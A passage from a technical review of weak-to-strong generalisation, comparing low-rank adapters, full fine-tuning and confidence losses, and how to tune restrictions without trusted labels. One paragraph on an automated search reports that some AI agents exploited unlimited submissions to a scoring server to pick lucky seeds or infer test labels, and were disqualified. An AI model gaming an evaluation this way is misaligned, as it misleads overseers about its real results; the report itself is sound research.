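Adapters did much worse in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026). Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues trained models to follow customer-service procedures with branches and loops, using example conversations that never state the procedure. Another language model scored how correctly the trained model carried out the procedure, from 1 to 5. The travel and Zoom support procedures have 14 steps each, and the insurance procedure has 55.

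| Procedure | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

On travel booking, the adapters brought at least 95% of conversations to an end, but often by skipping steps or missing required information. A second judge model also scored full fine-tuning higher in every comparison, but by smaller margins. On insurance claims, for example, it gave the rank-128 adapter 3.33 and full fine-tuning 4.17.

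Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the weight change the task needs. They measured how full fine-tuning changed each weight matrix, and found that even the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of the change, by squared size. An adapter could still do the task well, because different weight changes can produce the same behaviour. Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning made changes of very high rank, yet their rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on code instruction tuning.

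Some other evidence counts against a shortage of capacity. The rank-32 adapter predicted held-out travel conversations better than the fully fine-tuned model did, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.89. An adapter with too little capacity for the task should have predicted them worse. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the adapter learned the surface features of the text but not the underlying procedure.

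The training recipe may also have put the adapters at a disadvantage. Dennis and colleagues used one learning rate for all of them, the same conventional rate that had lowered the score of Alderete and colleagues' adapter by 3.4 points. They also scaled the adapters in a way that makes early updates grow with rank. The rank-128 adapter's first updates would have been about eight times as large as the rank-16 adapter's, by the calculation in *LoRA Without Regret*. This could explain why travel-booking scores fell at higher ranks, when they would be expected to rise if the adapters needed more capacity. The gap is large enough that limited capacity plausibly caused some of it, but how much is uncertain.

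The gap between a linear head and an adapter can be much larger than the gap between an adapter and full fine-tuning. Zimmerman, Bobe and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers*, trained a vision model to find man-made objects in sonar images of the seafloor. The model had learned from ordinary photographs. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the model finds the rare objects without raising many false alarms:

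| Training | Score | False alarms when finding 85% of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on frozen features | 0.300 | 3,555 |
| Rank-4 adapter | 0.686 | 631 |
| Rank-64 adapter | 0.679 | 643 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.698 | 615 |

The head lost more than half of the achievable score. A small network that Zimmerman and colleagues trained from scratch did better, at 0.563. They could not distinguish the adapters from full fine-tuning, but three runs of each provide only weak evidence that the methods are equal. Full fine-tuning scored an estimated 0.018 higher than the rank-64 adapters, plus or minus 0.060.

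A student can also lose abilities unrelated to the task, which PGR does not measure. Restricting the student's capacity tends to reduce this loss. In experiments by Biderman and colleagues, a fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on three tests of common sense and science after continued pretraining on code, while a model trained with a rank-256 adapter averaged 61.7%. Adapters also preserved these abilities better than weight decay or dropout did. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that models trained with adapters generally forget less than fully fine-tuned models, even when both fit the new task equally well, although they can forget more if the learning rate is too high.

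### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

Much of this variation probably depends on how much the student has to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes eliciting a latent ability, which a model has but does not readily show, from teaching an ability it lacks. The two can look the same before training, because a model may fail a test in either case.

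Eliciting an ability can take a very small update. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching, and that how much information a set of parameters can absorb predicts when adapters will perform worse than full fine-tuning.

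The kind of training matters as well. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built an adapter that can have as little as one trainable number. They used it to improve a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, where it started at 76%:

| Trainable parameters | Reinforcement learning (%) | Supervised fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
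| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a written solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is correct. A supervised model has to learn to reproduce them all, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the final answer.

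Although training on weak labels is supervised, yes-or-no labels resemble rewards more than written solutions in how little information they carry. Each label carries at most one bit, if one ignores the supervisor's exact confidence, so 13,000 labels carry at most 13,000 bits. A tiny adapter might therefore be enough for a yes-or-no task that the student already knows how to do, though Morris and colleagues did not test such a task.

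Prompting restricts the student even more, because it trains no parameters. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. With correct labels, prompting was much worse than fine-tuning for most model sizes but competitive on many tasks for the largest models. The same happened with weak labels, where prompting the largest students worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was still generally better than prompting.

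The student therefore lost less of its ability to this restriction as the models grew. The loss may shrink less on tasks that matter for alignment. Burns and colleagues point out that their models had probably seen similar language tasks during pretraining, and they expect this to help prompting more than fine-tuning.

If a small update can elicit the right answers, it can also elicit a mistake that the student already knows how to make. Limiting capacity works best when the student knows the task but would have to learn the supervisor's errors from scratch. It does little if the student can already predict what a human judge would say. It works worst when the task is new and the error is familiar. For example, an adapter might be too small to learn an insurance procedure but large enough to pick up a preference for long answers.

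It is hard to tell in advance which case applies. The customer-service procedures were new to the models, and the adapters performed poorly on them. Sonar images were also new to the vision model, but a rank-4 adapter was enough, so unfamiliar inputs do not necessarily require a large update.

### Discouraging copying without limiting capacity

A method that changes only the training loss does not reduce the student's capacity, so the student can still learn everything it could with full fine-tuning. The best-known example is the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, so the typical shortfall fell from about three quarters of the gap to about one fifth. In the example with a 60% supervisor, the same improvement would take a fully fine-tuned student from 65.5% to 77.6%, well above the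 72% of a probe that copied none of the supervisor's errors.

The confidence loss also made it less important to stop training at the right moment. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, using weak labels instead of correct ones to choose the stopping point lowered PGR by about 15 percentage points in ordinary training and about 5 with the confidence loss. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

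The loss mixes the student's own answer into each weak label. Once that answer has more than half the weight, the training target always falls on the student's side of 50%. The weak labels then affect how confident the student is trained to be, but cannot directly make it switch answers. Their influence is greatest early in training, while the weight on the student's answer is still rising.

The confidence loss protects a student that starts out with good judgement, but it also reinforces the student's own mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It helped little or did harm on some datasets, for example when the student and supervisor were close in size.

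Consistent with this, EleutherAI found only weak evidence of a benefit with smaller models. It guessed GPT-4's size to estimate where its two models would fall among those of Burns and colleagues, and found that the loss function had made little difference there either.

EleutherAI also tried two variations, but neither was convincingly better than the standard loss. One used the student's exact probabilities instead of its rounded answers, which amounts to penalizing uncertainty. The other trained the student only on examples where it was not yet confident, so that the weak labels could not override its most confident answers.

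### What an automated search found

The AI agents that reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences were free to restrict the student or to leave it unrestricted. Wen and colleagues used nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings and code. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student one with 4 billion. Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

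| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS and evolution | Favours weak labels that match a truth probe trained without labels, then adjusts an adapter to make answers confident and consistent | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Replaces each weak label with an estimate that also uses the strong model's own judgement | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Trains on the half of the data where the weak labels best fit the strong model's features | 0.75 |
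| MDL curriculum | Starts with the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then uses all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Makes the target less certain on examples that the student finds hard to learn | 0.62 |

These methods change which labels the student sees, how much each label counts, or the order in which the labels come, and none of them depends mainly on limiting what the student can represent.

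The highest-scoring method in the table uses a low-rank adapter. After a round of ordinary training, it makes small random changes to one of the adapter's matrices and moves towards those that improve a score. The score is high if the student is confident and chooses the same answer when the two options are swapped. It doesn't use the weak labels, so this stage doesn't train the student to copy them. The adapter probably helps by keeping the search small enough to be practical, rather than by blocking errors.

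Two other methods include something close to a restriction. The curriculum halves the learning rate when it moves on to the less reliable labels, which limits how much they can change the student. Overlap density chooses training examples with a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour test, much as EleutherAI did without success. But it discards half of the data where EleutherAI discarded a tenth, and it combines the probe and the test with two other signals. It places no further limit on the student that trains on the remaining examples.

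These results are not evidence that restrictions fail, because the agents may have tried few or none. Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven groups, such as data filtering, self-training and new loss functions, and no group was for limits on capacity. None of the four earlier methods that the researchers had tuned by hand limited capacity either.

The scores need some caution because the agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky random seeds or work out the correct labels of individual test questions. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) also reports tests of the two leading methods on new tasks. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the score of the best human-tuned method. The runner-up reached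 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on code, where the strong model's answers before training were much less reliable.

The EM method's reliance on the student's own judgement also seems to explain why it brought no clear gain on the larger Claude Sonnet 4. The method corrects weak labels using the untrained model's preference between two chat answers. Wen and colleagues asked for this preference as a single choice between A and B, and found it too weak to correct the labels usefully. They suspect that letting the model reason before choosing would have drawn out more of its knowledge.

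## How can the restriction be set without correct answers?

People usually choose a rank, a penalty or a layer by trying several and keeping the one that scores best on held-out examples. If the held-out labels also come from the weak supervisor, this method favours the student that best copies the supervisor. A small set of trusted answers is the most dependable alternative. About a hundred can be enough to compare two students, if people label only the questions where the students disagree.

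Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right. Three invented students have learned from its answers to other questions, under restrictions of different strength:

| Restriction | Right answers matched (of 700) | Mistakes copied (of 300) | Agreement with supervisor | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 690 | 270 | 96% | 72% |
| Medium | 670 | 140 | 81% | 83% |
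| Tight | 540 | 160 | 70% | 68% |

Choosing the student that agrees most with the weak labels would select the loose one, whose agreement is 15 points higher than the medium student's but whose accuracy is 11 points lower. Choosing the student with the lowest agreement would be even worse, because it would select the tight one, which is less accurate than its supervisor.

Held-out weak labels can still help detect a student that has memorised individual labels, since memorised exceptions do not help it predict the supervisor's answers to new questions. But learning the supervisor's systematic errors raises the student's agreement with the held-out labels too, so this check cannot detect them.

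### What choosing by weak labels costs

The closest measurement is the comparison of early-stopping criteria by Burns and colleagues. On the language datasets, stopping by correct labels gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than stopping by held-out weak labels, and 15 points higher than training to the end. This implies that stopping by weak labels gained about 5 points over training to the end.

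The 10-point figure may be slightly too high. Burns and colleagues used the test questions to choose the best stopping point, so some of its advantage could be luck. They note that noisy evaluation may overstate the best accuracies.

Choosing a rank or penalty by weak labels could lose about as much accuracy as choosing a stopping time that way. All three limit what the student learns, and in each case the setting that reproduces more of the supervisor's answers scores higher on weak labels. But the stopping result does not prove this, because the loss from a bad choice depends on how much the options differ. One training run can pass from an untrained student to a near-copy of the supervisor, while students with ranks 4 and 64 may end up equally accurate. Burns and colleagues found no rank that beat ordinary fine-tuning, so choosing the wrong one may have lost them little accuracy.

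In an example from *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024), noisy held-out labels worked well for choosing when to stop training but poorly for choosing a model's capacity. The training data had 42% of its labels switched to another class in a fixed pattern, and the held-out labels were equally noisy. Toner and Storkey first trained decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of simple tests and have more capacity the deeper they are. Choosing the depth with the held-out labels gave a tree 18 points less accurate than the best one. But when they trained a neural network on the same data, they could use noisy labels to find a good stopping point.

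Across ten noisy image datasets and six loss functions, using noisy labels to decide when to stop training matched using correct labels in 93% of cases, allowing for variation between runs. This depended on each input's most likely label still being correct. Once noise exceeded that level, the two stopping rules quickly diverged.

A weak supervisor breaks this condition wherever it gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, because the most likely weak label is then wrong. The good results for noisy image labels therefore do not show that the restriction can be set well using weak labels.

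Random flips are a much easier case. If a share $\eta$ of yes-or-no labels is flipped at random, with $\eta$ below one half, then

$$\text{error on noisy labels} = \eta + (1-2\eta)\times\text{true error}.$$

If 20% of the labels are flipped uniformly at random, students with true error rates of 10% and 20% have measured error rates of 26% and 32%. The difference shrinks, but the better student still has the lower measured error rate. Toner and Storkey prove that uniform random flips are the only kind of noise for which this ranking is reliable whatever the data and models.

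*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes a stopping rule that needs no held-out labels. It tracks changes in the model's predictions on its training examples to find when the model moves from fitting mostly correct labels to fitting wrong ones. The method relies on wrong labels disrupting the model's fit to the rest of the data, but a simple systematic error, such as answering "yes" to every long prompt, might cause little disruption.

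### Why lower agreement is not enough

If a student and supervisor disagree on a share $D$ of yes-or-no questions, and the student is right on a share $c$ of those, then

$$\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy} = D(2c-1).$$

We can measure $D$, the share of questions on which the student disagrees with its supervisor, without correct labels, but we need them to measure $c$, the share of those disagreements on which the student is right. In the example, the student with the medium restriction disagrees on 19% of questions and is right on 84% of those, so it scores 13 points higher than its supervisor. The student with the tight restriction disagrees on 30% but is right on only 47% of those, so it scores 2 points lower. More disagreement therefore doesn't show that a restriction is helping, because a restriction that makes the student worse at the task also increases disagreement.

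High agreement is more informative, because the student's gain cannot exceed $D$. The loose student agrees with its supervisor on 96% of questions, so it can be at most 4 points more accurate. Low agreement allows a larger gain or a larger loss.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar limit for logarithmic loss. The student's loss can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2-XL to predict which answers people found less harmful, using labels from the smallest GPT-2 model. After enough extra training, the student's accuracy fell below the supervisor's 90.95%, so the supervisor must have been right on most of the questions where the two still disagreed.

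Burns and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the weak labels. The student models reproduced the original weak labels less well, especially early in training, but their final results did not improve.

The misfit theorem is a poor guide to how tight a restriction should be, because it assumes that the student can represent the truth, and a tighter restriction makes that less likely.

The overlap measure of Xue and colleagues has a similar problem. It needs no correct labels once its settings are chosen, but in one experiment they tried up to 98 combinations of settings per dataset and reported the best result. Finding the combination that best predicts students' errors requires correct labels.

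Burns and colleagues suggest looking for students that give consistent answers, for example when someone rewords a question. A student that consistently predicts its supervisor's answers could also pass this test. Burns and colleagues list estimating a student's error without any labels as an open problem.

Li and Cai prove that no method can solve this problem in general. They construct two cases with identical data but different correct answers. Any method for deciding whether the student beats its supervisor must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

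### How many trusted answers does it take?

Consider two students with accuracies of 72% and 75%. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the students make unrelated mistakes, the number of test questions needed is

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{0.72\times0.28+0.75\times0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}400.$$

Students that differ only in rank or penalty will probably agree on most questions, and those questions do not affect which student is more accurate. If they disagree on a share $D$ of questions, the number needed is about

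$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{D-0.03^2}{0.03^2}.$$

People can run both students on unlabelled questions and then label only those where the answers differ:

| Questions on which the students disagree | Test questions needed | Trusted answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 20 |
| 10% | 860 | 90 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 350 |
| 39% (unrelated mistakes) | 3,390 | 1,320 |

Picking the better student with 90% probability, without requiring a statistically significant difference, takes about a fifth as many questions. If the students disagree just as often but are only 1.5 points apart, the comparison takes about four times as many.

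The same principle applies to squared error. Li and Cai show that unlabelled data are enough to calculate the difference between two students' errors except for one term, the average of

$$\text{correct answer}\times(\text{one student's prediction}-\text{the other's}).$$

A modest number of correct labels can estimate this average.

Comparing many settings can take more correct labels, depending on how much the candidates differ. Li and Cai simulated a related decision, whether training on each of several sets of weak labels would beat using the labels directly. They raised the number of decisions from 2 to 256 and required all of them to be right 90% of the time. The number of correct labels needed stayed at about 100 to 110 when the decisions were duplicates, but rose from 175 to 749 when they were independent. Neighbouring ranks often produce similar students, so a rank sweep may be closer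 to the duplicate case.

A trusted set also has to include questions the supervisor gets wrong. On the 700 questions that the invented supervisor answered correctly, the loose student, which copies the supervisor, scores 99% and the medium student 96%. If people can verify only easy questions, where the weak labels are usually right, the loose student will score higher on the trusted set too.

A random sample can easily miss rare errors. If an error affects 1% of questions, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no affected questions. Labelling only the questions on which two students disagree helps if one student avoids the error, but not if both copy it.

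Even with correct labels, researchers cannot find a good setting if none of the candidates is good. EleutherAI judged its probe settings against correct labels, and none stood out. It concluded that checking whether a student has generalised as intended requires a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision.

### Using correct labels for training instead

People who have some correct labels can also train on them. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between correct labels and weak labels that cost a tenth as much. They trained Llama 3 8B first on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and then on correct labels, using low-rank adapters in both stages.

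The table gives the best mix at each budget, averaged over three language datasets. One unit of budget buys one correct label or ten weak ones.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, buying only weak labels worked best, because the budget did not cover enough correct labels to train the student well. With a large budget, weak labels were not worth buying. With a budget in between, a mixture worked best, although the exact proportions may not matter much. At a budget of 1,025, training with a confidence loss also reached 82%, using 90% weak labels.

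Mallen and Belrose counted validation labels as part of the budget, so labels for checking a student left less money for training it. If a trusted answer costs ten times as much as a weak label, the 90 trusted answers needed to compare two students that disagree on 10% of questions would cost as much as 900 weak labels. If all the candidate restrictions lead to nearly the same accuracy, it is probably better to spend that money on more weak labels for training.

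Choosing which questions to label correctly can also help. At a budget of 257, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% when Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the questions on which the student was least certain after training on weak labels. This gain is small given the variation between runs.

Correct labels may be more useful for training when the student is more capable. On exam questions, 256 or 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama 3 8B, but they brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten correct labels, though it may have had other advantages, such as training that made exam questions especially easy. Still, if a few dozen correct labels are enough to train a student, there may be little reason to use them to tune a restriction for weak labels.

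### Reusing settings from other tasks

Another option is to tune the restriction on tasks with known answers and then reuse that setting on tasks without them. This assumes that the best setting is similar for both kinds of task.

Researchers already tune other settings on some models or datasets and reuse them on others. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and 8 of their 22 language datasets, then applied them to the full GPT-4 model and the other datasets. Mallen and Belrose tuned learning rates using correct labels on two datasets and reused them on the rest.

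A restriction may be harder to reuse across tasks than a learning rate, because how well it works depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. A low rank chosen on a task with random mistakes could be useless on a task where the supervisor favours long answers, even if the two sets of labels are equally accurate.

In Oh and colleagues' image experiments, prolonged training erased part of the student's gain only in the run with the most data, so a stopping rule tuned on a smaller dataset could stop training too late on a larger one.

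A whole training method that works well on one task may also do worse on another. AI agents at Anthropic spent a combined 800 hours of research and about $18,000 finding methods that scored well on a chat-preference task, but the best one did much worse on code.

A team that has several tasks with known answers can estimate in advance the risk of choosing a poor rank. It can choose a rank using all but one of the tasks, measure how much worse that rank performs than the best rank on the remaining task, and repeat this with each task held out. The estimate is only useful if the new task resembles these tasks, which will usually be easier than work that people cannot check.

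Reusing settings is less demanding than reusing a trained student. Le and colleagues found that reward models trained on correct labels from one domain were on average 5.22 points less accurate in a new domain than models trained on correct labels from the new domain. Using ordinary weak labels from the original domain instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by only another 1.15 points. If weak labels are about as good in the new domain, training a new student there with the original domain's settings may be better than reusing the old student.

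### Comparing capacities and estimating noise

Comparing students of different capacity can help set the restriction without any correct labels. Steele's comparison of two ranks is one example, though it can make a difficult correct label look wrong.

If two students with different restrictions disagree about their training examples but rarely about new questions, the less restricted one has probably memorised individual labels. If they also disagree about new questions, they have learned different general rules, and the less restricted student's rule may be better or worse. Students that agree can still both be wrong if they have learned the same systematic error.

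The remaining approach is to estimate the supervisor's noise and calculate the restriction from theory. For example, the best ridge penalty depends on the noise variance. This approach assumes that the theory correctly describes the supervisor's mistakes. Knowing the noise rate alone is not enough, because random and systematic errors can have the same rate.

More detailed knowledge of the errors can sometimes replace correct labels altogether. Suppose half of a set of questions have the answer "yes", and the supervisor answers "no" to a random 40% of those but makes no other mistakes. Two students have these results:

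| Student | Right on "yes" questions | Right on "no" questions | Agreement with supervisor | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | 77% | 85% |
| B | 95% | 85% | 72% | 90% |

Student A scores better on the weak labels, but someone who knows the supervisor's error rates can work out that B is better. Every weak "yes" is correct, so the students' answers to those questions show how often each student is right when the true answer is "yes". If a student says "yes" more often than this rate predicts, the extra "yes" answers must be mistakes on "no" questions. Toner and Storkey describe a general correction of this kind.

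The correction fails if the supervisor errs mainly on hard questions. The questions it labels "yes" are then the easier ones, so the students' success on them overstates how well they do on the rest.

Estimating the error rates also requires either correct labels or further assumptions. If there are at least three supervisors and their errors are suitably independent, their agreement can give some information about how reliable each one is. Li and Cai show that even under a favourable version of this assumption, unlabelled data leave one number undetermined when choosing how to weight the supervisors, and cannot establish whether a student beats its supervisor. Unlabelled data also cannot confirm that the assumption holds.
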